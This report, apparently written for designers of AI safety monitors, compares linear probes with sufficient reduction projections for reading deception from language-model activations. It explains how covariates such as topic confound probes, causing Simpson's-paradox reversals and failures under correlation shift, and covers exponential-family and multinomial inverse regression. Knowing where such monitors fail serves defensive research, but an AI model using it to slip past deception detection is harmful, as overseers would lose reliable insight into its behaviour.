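# Sufficient reduction projections and linear probes: reading one concept from a model's activations while controlling for others

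## What a monitor reads from a model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept, such as deception, from the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. Probes appeal to people who build safety monitors mainly because they need little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes did about as well as medium-sized language models on the same monitoring task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Probes need so little because they reuse numbers that the monitored model has already computed.

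A sufficient reduction (SR) projection is a statistical tool that, like a linear probe, turns a long list of numbers into one score by weighting and adding them. A probe's weights are trained to predict a label, while an SR projection takes its weights from a fitted model of how the data change with that label and other labels at the same time. When the labels are correlated, the two methods can give quite different scores, and it isn't obvious which one a monitor should use.

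### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 coordinates. The coordinates aren't named for concepts, so anyone who wants to find deception in them needs labelled examples.

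Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, went through the procedure for four concepts, one of them ambition. They had a language model write 11,854 short texts in pairs, both texts of a pair following the same sentence template, with ambition present in one and absent from the other. They ran every text through Llama-3-8B and kept one vector per text: either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. Training on 70% of these labelled vectors then set one weight per coordinate. For an activation with coordinates a₁ to a_d, such a probe computes

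score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d,

often with a constant added. A sigmoid function squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and Abdelwahab and colleagues took an output above 0.5 to mean that the concept was present.

A monitor usually has to judge a whole conversation, so its designer must also decide how to combine many activations into one vector. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted average. The choice can matter a lot. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes on the last token alone were consistently bad at detecting high-stakes conversations, probably because the stakes depend on everything said before.

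A probe's high accuracy shows little more than that the activations contain information about the label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a model may not rely on a feature that a probe can decode. A probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. To correct for this, they train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's.

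### From a score to an alert

A monitor raises an alert when the score passes a threshold chosen by its operator. For a deception monitor, the false-positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that set off an alert, and the detection rate is the share of deceptive transcripts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. If a service handles a million honest conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alerts daily. That may be tolerable if an alert only sends the conversation to a slower and better checker, but it is intolerable if an alert locks a user's account.

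AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, lets us compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. This interpretation comes from medicine, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Because AUROC covers every threshold, including those too lax to use in practice, a detector can have a good AUROC but a poor detection rate at 1% false positives.

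### When the topic gives the label away

Suppose a team collects 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts to train a deception probe. Most of the deceptive ones come from a simulated trading desk, where the model had a reason to lie to its manager, while most of the honest ones come from people asking for help with cooking. A probe can score well by detecting whether a transcript is about finance, because the training procedure doesn't distinguish deception from any other difference that predicts the label. A test set built in the same way will not expose the mistake.

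The target is the concept the monitor is meant to detect, which here is deception. A covariate is any other labelled attribute of the same text, such as its topic.

In real datasets, two concepts can overlap completely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes that researchers fit only on contexts where the model should answer truthfully. In those contexts, the true answer is always the answer the task prescribes, so the data fit a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" equally well. Deception probes have had less extreme versions of this problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists spurious correlations and false positives on non-deceptive responses among their known failures.

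Careful dataset construction helps. Abdelwahab and colleagues used paired templates, and McKenzie and colleagues removed training samples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" made the label too easy to predict. But a team can only balance the covariates it has thought of, and examples of real deception may be too scarce to balance at all. The alternative is to keep the unbalanced data and adjust for the covariates statistically, in which case the kind of covariate matters.

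A **confounder** is a covariate that is correlated with the target in the training data and also changes the activations. Topic is a confounder in the trading-desk example. Epidemiologists prefer a stricter definition, though they have disagreed about its wording. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) defines a confounder as a covariate that precedes the exposure (here, the target) and belongs to some minimal set of covariates whose control removes the bias. Applying that definition requires a causal diagram, which people building a probe rarely have, so this report uses the looser one.

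A **mediator** is a step through which the target acts. If deceiving someone makes a model's answers vaguer, and vagueness changes the activations, then vagueness is a mediator. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where an applicant's gender may influence the choice of department, and the department influences the chance of admission. Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the target's effect that passes through it.

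A **collider** is a common effect of the target and a covariate. Suppose human reviewers flag a transcript if it looks deceptive or concerns money, and the team trains only on flagged transcripts. A flagged transcript that isn't about money was most likely flagged for looking deceptive, so deception and finance are negatively correlated in the training set even if they are unrelated in the world. The classic case is Berkson's paradox, in which two independent diseases appear to exclude each other among hospital patients because either one is enough for admission. Controlling for a collider in a regression introduces the same kind of bias. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) gives a worked example from physics education research in which the true coefficient is 0.20, but adding a collider to the regression produces an estimate of −0.19.

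A covariate's column label doesn't show which role it plays. For example, vagueness is a mediator if deceiving makes the model vague, but a confounder if whoever wrote the deceptive examples happened to use a vague template, and the counts could be identical in both cases.

### Marginal and partial association

The invented counts below illustrate the trading-desk example. To keep the arithmetic short, they cover only one coordinate of the activation, recorded as high or low.

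| Topic | Label | Transcripts | Coordinate high | Share high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Deceptive | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Trading | Honest | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Cooking | Deceptive | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Cooking | Honest | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Both | Deceptive | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| Both | Honest | 100 | 32 | 32% |

The marginal association is how the activations differ with the target when the covariates are left to vary along with it. In the bottom two rows, the coordinate is high in 58% of deceptive transcripts and 32% of honest ones, a gap of 26 percentage points. The partial association is how the activations differ with the target when the covariates are held fixed. Among trading transcripts, the coordinate is high in 70% of deceptive ones and 80% of honest ones. Among cooking transcripts, it is high in 10% of deceptive ones and 20% of honest ones. Within either topic, a high value is therefore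 10 percentage points less common in deceptive transcripts than in honest ones.

Topic produces the reversal. Trading transcripts usually have a high value whether or not anyone is lying, and 80 of the 100 deceptive transcripts are about trading. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *Chapter 2* call this Simpson's paradox, in which the marginal association has the opposite direction from each conditional association. Even without a reversal, a monitor would be unreliable if the conditional associations were zero, because its probe would then read only topic.

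In the same counts, whether a high coordinate is evidence for or against deception depends on whether one already knows the transcript's topic. Half of the 200 transcripts are deceptive, as are 58 of the 90 with a high coordinate, so someone who learns only that the coordinate is high should raise the probability of deception from 50% to 64%. Someone who already knows that the transcript is about trading starts at 80% and should lower that to 78% (56 of 72) on learning that the coordinate is high. For cooking, the probability falls from 20% to 11%.

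A monitor that follows the marginal association raises an alert when the coordinate is high. On transcripts with the training mix, its AUROC is 0.63, which is weak but better than chance. Suppose that in deployment deceptive and honest transcripts each split evenly between the two topics, while the share of each with a high value stays the same within each topic. The monitor then flags 40% of deceptive transcripts and 50% of honest ones, and its AUROC drops to 0.45. Such a change in how often target and covariates occur together is called a correlation shift. A monitor that alerts on low values instead, as the partial association suggests, would score 0.55 after the shift but only 0.37 on the original mix. Which association gives the better monitor here therefore depends on the mix. While the correlation between topic and deception holds, topic is evidence about deception, and a score that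 leaves it out can rank transcripts worse.

### Sufficient statistics

SR projections are based on sufficiency, an idea the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced around 1920. A statistic is any summary of the data, and it is sufficient for an unknown quantity if the rest of the data gives no more information about that quantity. Formally, the distribution of the full data given the statistic does not depend on the unknown quantity.

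For example, suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, independently on each toss. A particular sequence of n tosses with y heads has probability p^y (1 − p)^(n−y). The probability of getting y heads in any order is that expression multiplied by C(n, y), the number of sequences with y heads. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels p, so given y heads, each possible sequence has probability 1/C(n, y), whatever the value of p. If three tosses give two heads, the orders HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/3. Learning which order occurred doesn't help estimate p, so the number of heads is sufficient.

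Working out conditional distributions is laborious, and the factorisation criterion gives a shortcut. Penn State's *Lesson 24* states it as follows: a statistic u(x) is sufficient for θ exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

f(x; θ) = φ(u(x); θ) · h(x),

where φ involves the data only through u(x), and h does not involve θ. For the coin, φ is p^y (1 − p)^(n−y) and h is simply 1.

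Any one-to-one function of a sufficient statistic is also sufficient, so passing a probe's score through a sigmoid loses no information, while cutting it at a threshold generally loses some. Sufficiency also depends on the assumed statistical model. If heads tended to follow heads in the coin example, the order of the tosses would carry information and the count alone would no longer be sufficient.

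### The exponential family

Certain probability distributions have sufficient statistics of a very simple kind. Efron, in *Exponential Families in Theory and Practice*, writes the one-parameter exponential family as

g(y) = exp(ηy − ψ(η)) · g₀(y).

Here η is the natural parameter, ψ(η) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and g₀ does not depend on η. The data and the parameter appear together only in the product ηy. For independent observations the exponents add, so the sum of the observations is sufficient for η. Efron notes that, under mild conditions, only distributions of this form allow this kind of sufficiency.

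The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts such as how often a word appears in a document, belongs to the family. If the expected count is μ, the natural parameter is log μ, ψ is μ and g₀(y) is 1/y!. The Gaussian with mean μ and known standard deviation σ also belongs to the family. The lecture notes *Exponential Families* give its natural parameter as μ/σ when the data are measured in units of σ.

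Suppose a word's expected count is either 6 or 3. If the word occurs y times, the logarithm of the ratio of that count's probability under the higher rate to its probability under the lower is y · log 2 − 3, or about 0.69y − 3. Each further occurrence therefore adds the same amount of evidence for the higher rate, and five or more occurrences favour it. For a Gaussian with σ = 1, comparing mean 1 with mean 0 gives y − ½, which is also linear in y. Across many independent coordinates, these logarithms add up to a weighted sum of the data plus a constant, which is the form of a linear probe's score. An SR projection relies on the same fact, with weights that come from how much each label shifts each natural parameter.

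With a single label, then, "all the evidence in the data" has a definite meaning, and a weighted sum can capture it. The phrase becomes ambiguous when there is a second label. In the invented table, a high value was evidence of deception if the reader didn't know the topic, but evidence of honesty if they did. A monitor reduces the activation to one score, so its designer has to decide whether that score should reflect the marginal association, which ignores the topic, or the partial association, which controls for it.

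## Why a projection can hold all the evidence about one concept

Under an exponential-family model, one weighted sum of the data for each label is enough to capture the partial association. The proof is a few lines of algebra.

### Modelling the data given the labels

A probe is a forward regression, because it predicts a label from the data. Inverse regression models the data given the label, so it has to model thousands of coordinates even though the monitor only needs the label. This is useful because it can identify a summary of the data that predicts the label as well as the full data do. *Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) explains that, when labels and data are both random, a summary has this property if it is sufficient in Fisher's sense, with the label in place of the unknown parameter.

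Suppose the probability of data c given label v factorises as h(c) · g(z, v), where z is a summary of c. To get the probability of v given c, Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability of v and divides by the sum of the same product over all labels. The factor h(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels, and the result depends on c only through z, whatever the prior. A researcher can therefore find z in a model of the data, where the factorisation is easy to see, and then use it to predict labels.

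Ker-Chau Li's sliced inverse regression (1991) used this idea without a full probability model. *Sufficient dimension reduction with additional information* (Hung, Liu and Lu, 2014) describes how the method standardises the data, sorts the examples into slices by label, averages the data within each slice and looks for the directions along which the averages differ most. A binary label gives two slices, so the method can find at most one direction. If a label changes the spread of the data but not the average, the method finds no direction.

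Cook replaced the slices with explicit models. He began with normally distributed coordinates that are independent given the label and have equal variances, then extended the result to one-parameter exponential families, which he and Lexin Li studied further in 2009. These exponential-family models still assume that the coordinates are independent given the label, but word counts in a document of fixed length can't be, because each use of one word leaves less room for the others. Taddy proved the result for the multinomial distribution, the standard model for such counts, in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (2010). In *Distributed Multinomial Regression* (2015), he explained what the result implies for each label when there are many.

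### The factorisation

Let c₁ to c_d be the coordinates of the data, which could be word counts or the coordinates of an activation. Let v₁ to v_p be the labels of the same text, such as deception and topic. The model gives coordinate j the natural parameter

η_j = α_j + φ_j1 v₁ + … + φ_jp v_p.

Here α_j is a baseline, and φ_jk is the loading of coordinate j on label k. For a Poisson word count, a loading of 0.69 (log 2) means that the label doubles the word's rate. In matrix notation the model is η = α + Φ′v, where Φ has one row per label and one column per coordinate. The probability of the data is

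p(c | v) = h(c) · exp(c₁η₁ + … + c_dη_d − ψ(v)),

where h does not involve the labels and ψ is again the normaliser. We can now substitute the formula for η_j and collect the terms that belong to each label:

c₁η₁ + … + c_dη_d = (α₁c₁ + … + α_dc_d) + v₁z₁ + … + v_pz_p,

with z_k = φ_1k c₁ + … + φ_dk c_d.

The sum z_k is the SR score for label k. Its weights are the loadings on that label. The probability therefore splits into two factors:

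p(c | v) = [h(c) · exp(α₁c₁ + … + α_dc_d)] · exp(v₁z₁ + … + v_pz_p − ψ(v)).

The factor in square brackets does not depend on the labels, and the other factor depends on the data only through the scores z₁ to z_p. By the factorisation criterion, the vector of scores z = Φc is therefore sufficient for the vector of labels v. The projection reduces thousands of coordinates to one number per label and, under the model, loses no information about the labels.

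Here are invented word rates for the trading-desk example. Each entry is the expected number of uses in a transcript, and the two counts are independent Poisson variables.

| Transcript | "promise" | "shares" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, honest | 2 | 1 |
| Cooking, deceptive | 4 | 1 |
| Trading, honest | 1 | 6 |
| Trading, deceptive | 2 | 6 |

Deception doubles the rate of "promise" and does not change the rate of "shares". A trading topic halves the rate of "promise" and multiplies the rate of "shares" by six. The deception score is therefore 0.69 times the count of "promise", and the trading score is 1.79 times the count of "shares" minus 0.69 times the count of "promise".

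### One label at a time

A deception monitor has no use for the topic label in itself, so we would like to know whether the deception score is enough alone. It is, provided that the topic is known. Fix every label except v_k. The terms v_l z_l for the other labels now involve only data and known constants, so they can move into the first factor:

p(c | v) = [h(c) · exp(α₁c₁ + … + α_dc_d + the sum of v_l z_l over l ≠ k)] · exp(v_k z_k − ψ(v)).

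Only the second factor involves the unknown label v_k, and it depends on the data only through z_k. So the single score z_k is sufficient for v_k, given the other labels. Taddy stresses that such a score corresponds to partial association, because each loading describes how a coordinate changes with one label while the others stay fixed.

The same weights work for every value of the covariates only because the model adds up the effects of the labels. Suppose deception doubled the rate of "promise" in cooking transcripts and halved it in trading transcripts. The model would need an extra term for the combination of deception and trading, and the weight on "promise" would be +0.69 for cooking and −0.69 for trading. One score would still be sufficient within each topic, but its weights would differ between topics.

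### The log-odds identity

For a binary label, the factorisation gives an exact formula for the probability that a monitor wants. Write Bayes' rule once for v_k = 1 and once for v_k = 0, with the other labels fixed at the same values, and divide. The square-bracketed factor cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

log-odds of v_k given the data and covariates = z_k − [ψ(v_k = 1) − ψ(v_k = 0)] + prior log-odds of v_k given the covariates.

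The score z_k is the only term that depends on the data. Each extra use of "promise" adds 0.69 to the log-odds of deception, which doubles the odds.

The bracket is a normalising term that sets how large the score must be before it counts as evidence for the label. For independent Poisson counts, ψ is the total expected count, so the bracket is the number of extra words expected in a deceptive transcript. That is 2 in cooking transcripts (a rise from 2 to 4) and 1 in trading transcripts (a rise from 1 to 2). The term differs between topics because the expected score differs. Honest cooking transcripts have an average deception score of 1.39, and honest trading transcripts 0.69. The expected value of an SR score can therefore change when a covariate changes and the target does not, so the score is not, in general, covariate-invariant. The normalising term accounts for this difference in the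 log-odds formula.

The prior log-odds reflect how common deception is at the given covariate values, before anyone looks at the data. In the trading-desk example's training set, 80% of trading transcripts and 20% of cooking transcripts were deceptive, so the prior log-odds are +1.39 for trading and −1.39 for cooking. A correlation shift changes this term. If the word rates stay the same within each combination of labels, the other two terms don't change, so an operator who learns the new frequencies can correct the probabilities without refitting the loadings.

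If "promise" appears three times in a transcript, the deception score is 2.08. For a cooking transcript, the log-odds of deception are 2.08 − 2 − 1.39 = −1.31, a probability of 21%. For a trading transcript, they are 2.08 − 1 + 1.39 = 2.47, a probability of 92%.

With multinomial counts, the normalising term is proportional to the document's length, so the formula also requires that length. Taddy shows that dividing the scores by length preserves sufficiency if only the word frequencies, not the length, matter for predicting the label. That condition is hard to reconcile with the multinomial model, because if a document doubles in length and its word frequencies stay the same, the score and the normalising term both double, and so does the evidence.

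### When the covariates are unknown

A deployed monitor may not have a topic label. Without one, it has to average the two probabilities above, weighted by how likely each topic is given the data. Those weights depend on information in the data that the deception score leaves out, so the score is no longer sufficient.

Suppose two transcripts in the invented example each use "promise" three times, but the first never uses "shares" and the second uses it six times. Their deception scores are identical because "shares" has a loading of zero on deception. But if half of all transcripts are about trading, Bayes' rule gives a 22% probability of deception for the first and 92% for the second. The count of "shares" changes the probability because it indicates the topic, which affects both the prior and the normalising term.

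The full vector of scores is still sufficient without a topic label, because its sufficiency doesn't depend on knowing any labels. Under the model, a monitor loses no information if it keeps both the deception score and the trading score. Discarding the trading score loses information, but keeping it exposes the monitor to correlation shifts, because the rule that combines the two scores depends on how often trading and deception occur together.

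### Gaussian data

Activations are real numbers and not counts, so a normal distribution is the more natural starting point. (Whether activations really satisfy such a model is a separate matter.) Suppose that, with all the labels fixed, the data have a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the same for every combination of labels. Let the mean be

m = μ + b₁v₁ + … + b_pv_p,

where the vector b_k lists how far label k moves the mean of each coordinate. In this model the b_k are the loadings. The exponent of the normal density expands to

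−½(c − m)′Σ⁻¹(c − m) = −½c′Σ⁻¹c + c′Σ⁻¹m − ½m′Σ⁻¹m.

The first term on the right contains no labels, so it belongs to h(c). The last contains no data, so it belongs to ψ. The middle term links data and labels, and it yields the score

z_k = b_k′Σ⁻¹c.

The weights are therefore Σ⁻¹b_k, the inverse covariance matrix times the loadings. Σ is the covariance of the noise around the mean for each combination of labels. It isn't the covariance of the whole dataset, which also includes the differences between those means. Cook proves the corresponding result for a single response.

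The inverse matters because one coordinate can help cancel the noise in another. Suppose two coordinates have noise with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the label raises the mean of the first by 1 but does not change the mean of the second. The formula gives weights of 2.78 and −2.22. The second weight is negative because when the second coordinate is high, shared noise has probably raised the first too, and subtracting the second removes some of that noise. These weights give an AUROC of 0.88. Using the loadings themselves as weights would ignore the second coordinate and give an AUROC of only 0.76.

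For a binary label, the normalising term is the score of the point midway between the two class means at the given covariate values. The log-odds are b_k′Σ⁻¹ times the vector from that midpoint to c, plus the prior log-odds. With one label and no covariates, this is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. Cook also shows that an inverse regression on a single label, with no restrictions on the covariance matrix, gives the same direction as ordinary least squares. A least-squares probe for deception therefore has the same direction as an SR projection fitted to deception alone. The directions can differ once the inverse regression includes covariates that are correlated with deception.

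### When a weighted sum is not enough

The quadratic term −½c′Σ⁻¹c dropped out because it was the same for both values of the label. If deceptive transcripts have covariance Σ₁ and honest ones Σ₀, it no longer cancels, and the log-odds gain the term

½c′(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)c.

The evidence can involve squares and products of coordinates, which no weighted sum of the coordinates can represent. Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in honest transcripts and 2 in deceptive ones. For a value y, the evidence for deception is 0.375y² − 0.69, which is positive when y is above 1.36 or below −1.36. The coordinate has an AUROC of only 0.5, because deceptive values are as likely to be very low as very high, while its square has an AUROC of 0.70. Cook gives a version with many dimensions, where the label changes only the variance along one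 direction and the square of the projection onto that direction is sufficient.

The problem is milder when the covariance depends on a covariate but not on the target. For example, trading transcripts might have noisier activations than cooking transcripts, whether or not anyone is lying. Within a topic, the quadratic terms cancel and a weighted sum is again sufficient. But the weights depend on the inverse covariance for that topic, so each topic may need its own weights.

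*Sufficient reductions in regression with mixed predictors* (Bura, Forzani and colleagues, 2021) gives a general rule that covers these cases. If we write the distribution of the data in exponential-family form, which may involve squares and products of the coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves, the smallest sufficient reduction combines only those quantities whose natural parameters change with the label. This rule, which relies on a 2016 result by Bura, Duarte and Forzani, explains why the reduction contains no squares when the data are Gaussian with a constant covariance. The natural parameters of the squares come from Σ⁻¹, which doesn't change with the label.

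For binary (on/off) coordinates, the reduction can again include products. Bura and colleagues model binary data with pairwise interactions, and the label may change how strongly two coordinates are associated. If it does, the reduction includes their product, which equals 1 only when both are on. With 1,000 binary coordinates, there are 499,500 possible pairs. A purely linear score assumes that the label changes how often each coordinate is on but not how the coordinates interact.

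### Conditional sufficiency without a distribution

All of these results assume a named family of distributions. Statisticians also define conditional sufficiency without one. A set of weighted sums of the data is sufficient in this sense if, once we know those sums and the covariates, the rest of the data is independent of the target. Francesca Chiaromonte, Cook and Bing Li introduced the partial central subspace in 2002, and Hung and colleagues define it as the intersection of all subspaces spanned by the weight vectors of such a set. The ordinary central subspace is defined the same way, but without the covariates in the condition.

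The partial central subspace and the central subspace can differ greatly, as an example from Hung and colleagues shows. Let the data X have independent standard normal coordinates. A covariate W has mean β′X, and the target Y has mean γ′X + aW. When W is known, γ′X is all we need from the data to predict Y, so the partial central subspace is the line along γ. Without W, we have to use its prediction β′X instead. The mean of Y is then (γ + aβ)′X, so the central subspace is the line along γ + aβ. If γ = −aβ, the data can't help predict Y unless W is known.

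Hung and colleagues also prove a counterpart of keeping all the scores. The partial central subspace for the target and the central subspace for the covariate together span a space that contains everything the data can contribute to predicting both the target and the covariate. This space always contains the central subspace for the target. In the example, γ + aβ is a linear combination of γ and β.

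In the exponential-family model with additive labels, the weights of z_k span the partial central subspace for v_k, so this subspace normally has one dimension. Without that model, the subspace can have more dimensions. For example, if deception can be read from the activations along one direction in trading transcripts and along another in cooking transcripts, the partial central subspace contains both directions, and no single weighted sum is sufficient for both topics.

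Even a single direction may not yield a usable alarm, because the subspace identifies which part of the data to keep but doesn't provide a score for which higher always means more suspicious. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (Soale, 2026) gives an example with three binary variables. Applied to a monitor, the example has a target and a coordinate that are independent coin flips, and a covariate that is 1 exactly when they differ. The coordinate alone doesn't help predict the target. Together with the covariate it determines the target, but a high value means "yes" when the covariate is 0 and "no" when it is 1.

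The smallest sufficient subspace may not exist, either. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) notes that the intersection of several sufficient subspaces can fail to be sufficient, although fairly mild conditions rule this out. In Soale's example, the target is the sum of the first coordinate, the covariate and some noise, and the covariate equals the second coordinate. Given the covariate, the first coordinate is sufficient, and so is the sum of the two coordinates. The subspaces they span share only the zero vector. If a model's activations encode topic perfectly, conditional sufficiency alone can't determine how much of the topic direction to include in a deception score, and the possible scores behave very differently when the topic is unknown.

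### True loadings and estimated loadings

The sufficiency theorems apply to scores computed with the true loadings. Cook writes that sufficient reductions "may contain unknown parameters", whereas ordinary sufficient statistics can be computed directly from the data. Anyone who uses an SR projection therefore has to estimate the loadings. Taddy says that he works with estimated projections and hopes the loadings are accurate enough for the scores to be useful.

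Small errors in the estimated loadings can make the deception score depend partly on a covariate such as topic, even when the fitted model included it as a label. In the invented example, the true loading of "shares" on deception is zero. If the estimate were 0.1, the six uses of the word in an average trading transcript would add 0.6 to the deception score and multiply the apparent odds of deception by 1.8.

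Omitted covariates are a harder problem, because more data from the same source won't fix them. Taddy requires any variable left out of the model to be independent of the text given the included labels. A variable that affects the text separately should be included in the inverse regression, and the projection is then sufficient conditional on that variable as well. If deceptive transcripts came mostly from one annotator with a distinctive style, and nobody recorded the annotator, the deception loadings would also capture that style. The algebra would still hold, but the score would be sufficient under a false model.

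Bura and colleagues show that if the model is correct and the number of coordinates stays fixed as examples are added, the error in their estimated projection shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

For Gaussian data, much of the difficulty is in estimating the covariance matrix. Cook simulated data with ten correlated coordinates and measured the angle between the estimated weights and the true ones. With 50 examples, ordinary least squares was off by an average of 0.51 degrees and sliced inverse regression by 19.2 degrees. A version of inverse regression that used the true covariance matrix was off by only 0.0034 degrees. The better methods had small errors because the response varied a great deal compared with the noise, but even the ordinary least squares error was more than 100 times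 the error with the true covariance matrix. A covariance matrix has 55 distinct entries for ten coordinates and about 8.4 million for the 4,096-coordinate activations of Llama-3-8B.

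## Fitting the projection to text with thousands of covariates

The multinomial model already specifies how word counts vary together, so it needs no separate covariance matrix. But it has a loading for every pair of word and label. Taddy's study of Yelp reviews had 13,938 words and 11,940 labels, so the model had about 166 million loadings.

The multinomial model also ties all those loadings together. It gives word j in document i the probability

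q_ij = exp(η_ij) / (exp(η_i1) + … + exp(η_id)),

where η_ij is, as before, the word's baseline plus its loadings times the document's labels, and d is the number of words in the vocabulary. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a change in one word's loadings changes the probability of every other word. Computing the likelihood even once requires that sum for every document. Taddy's earlier method saves most of this work by adding documents together, and his later method fits each word separately.

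### Adding up documents with the same labels

Under the model, documents with the same labels have the same word probabilities, so their combined counts are also multinomial. In multinomial inverse regression (MNIR), Taddy adds up the word counts of all documents that share a label value and fits the loadings to the totals. Under the model, this gives exactly the same estimates as fitting the documents one by one. In one example, 6,147 restaurant reviews with ratings from one to five stars are reduced to five rows of totals.

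He compared MNIR's predictions with those of other methods on these reviews and on speeches by 529 members of the US Congress. The other methods included topic models, support vector machines and the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients and so sets many to zero. MNIR predicted better and ran faster in almost every comparison. Only topic models with 25 or 50 topics came close, on one task, and they needed 15 to 50 times as much computation.

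Loadings fitted to totals describe how a label changes word use on average across authors. Taddy (2012), in *Measuring political sentiment on Twitter*, warns that these loadings are misspecified for a single document, so the score they give isn't theoretically sufficient for that document's label. One reason is that the words in a document aren't independent draws. In an extreme case where every speaker says everything twice, the word shares and the loadings stay the same, but the score counts each piece of evidence twice, so Bayes' rule would give a probability too close to 0 or 1.

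Taddy corrects for this in a second stage by fitting a small forward regression that predicts the label from the score. In the example, the slope would be one half, which exactly cancels the double counting. But the slope rescales every word's weight by the same factor. If speakers repeat only some words, it can't give those words the smaller weights they need relative to the others.

The Twitter study also relaxes the assumption that a label has the same effect whatever the covariates are. Taddy wanted to classify 2.1 million posts about five US politicians as positive, neutral or negative, but the same word can be praise for one politician and an insult to another. He gave each word a general loading on sentiment plus a separate adjustment for each politician. Each post gets two scores, one from the general loadings and one from the adjustments. His training data collapsed to 17 rows: three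 sentiments for each of five politicians, plus general tweets with happy or sad emoticons.

Collapsing stops helping when there are many covariates. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations, and with thousands of labels nearly every document has a unique combination.

### Why words are the sample size

An ordinary regression from text to a label has one observation per document. The multinomial model treats every word as a separate draw, independent of the others once the labels are known. In *Rejoinder*, Taddy (2013) proves that under this assumption, with a fixed vocabulary, the variance of the estimated loadings falls in inverse proportion to the total number of words. The Yelp data have 215,879 reviews but 17.6 million words, or about 81 per review.

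Suppose a rare word occurs 40 times in deceptive transcripts and 20 times in honest ones, and the two groups have the same total length. With deception as the only label, the estimated loading is log 2, or 0.69, and its standard error is roughly the square root of 1/40 + 1/20, or 0.27. The model gives the same estimate and standard error whether the 60 uses come from ten transcripts or a thousand.

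Repetition makes a great difference in practice. When every word comes in pairs, the 60 uses represent only 30 independent choices, and the standard error is 0.39. A single talkative author can distort the estimates more. In the congressional data, Taddy found that a few large loadings came from one speaker each. For example, only one senator used the phrase "violent sexual predator" for more than 0.1% of his speech.

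The number of documents still matters in the forward regression, where each document is one observation, but that regression may have only one slope to estimate. Taddy shows that, as the number of words grows, the error of the two-stage method approaches that of a regression on a single score with known loadings. He also cites Efron, who showed in 1975 that when two well-separated groups are normal with the same covariance, a classifier derived from that model is 1.5 to 3 times as efficient as logistic regression. Both gains come from assuming a distribution for the data, and Taddy concedes that the information this assumption adds could less generously be called "bias".

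### One regression per word

Distributed multinomial regression (DMR) removes the shared denominator. It relies on an old fact about Poisson counts: if the counts of different words are independent Poisson variables, then, given their total, they are multinomial with the same loadings. The Poisson version gives word j in document i the expected count

exp(μ_i + η_ij),

where μ_i adjusts for the length of the document. If μ_i were known, the likelihood would split into one separate regression for each word. The trouble is that the best-fitting value of μ_i is

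log m_i − log(exp(η_i1) + … + exp(η_id)),

where m_i is the document's length in words. The sum over the whole vocabulary has come back, and every regression would have to wait for all the others.

Taddy drops the sum and sets μ_i to log m_i. Each word's expected count is then the document's length times a share that depends only on that word's loadings. The regressions can run on different machines without exchanging anything. On the Yelp data, 64 workstations with 16 cores each finished the whole job in about half an hour.

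Without penalties, the shortcut is exact for a single yes-or-no label, but not in general. Suppose a word makes up 30% of an ordinary text, and each of two labels doubles that share. For a text with both labels, the formula predicts a share of 120%. The multinomial denominator would prevent this, but a separate Poisson regression can avoid it only by distorting the loadings. Real words are much rarer, but their predicted shares can still add up to more or less than 100%.

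Taddy's case for the shortcut is mostly empirical. He tried it on 214 glass shards of six types, where every "document" has length one and the Poisson assumption is plainly false. Even so, the full multinomial model had no clear advantage in predicting the types of new shards.

However, good predictions don't guarantee accurate loadings. Fan, Okar and Shi (2024), in *Iterative Distributed Multinomial Regression*, stress that the shortcut is inconsistent except in special cases, so its estimates may not approach the true loadings even with unlimited data. They instead fit the separate regressions, use the resulting loadings to recompute μ_i with the full formula, and then fit the regressions again. With enough repetitions, the estimates converge to those of the full multinomial model. In a simulation with 150 words and 2,000 documents, ten rounds were about as accurate as fitting the full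 model directly and took roughly a tenth of the time.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the starting point. In another simulation, with 20 words and 500 documents, Fan and colleagues started from Taddy's estimates and still had a mean squared error of 0.0303 after 20 rounds, compared with 0.0007 for the full model. Starting from simple regressions that compare each word with one reference word, as they recommend, brought the error down to 0.0008. On the Yelp data, their estimates settled within a few rounds and predicted about as well as existing approaches. The correction therefore seems to matter more for interpreting the loadings than for prediction.

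### Penalising targets more than controls

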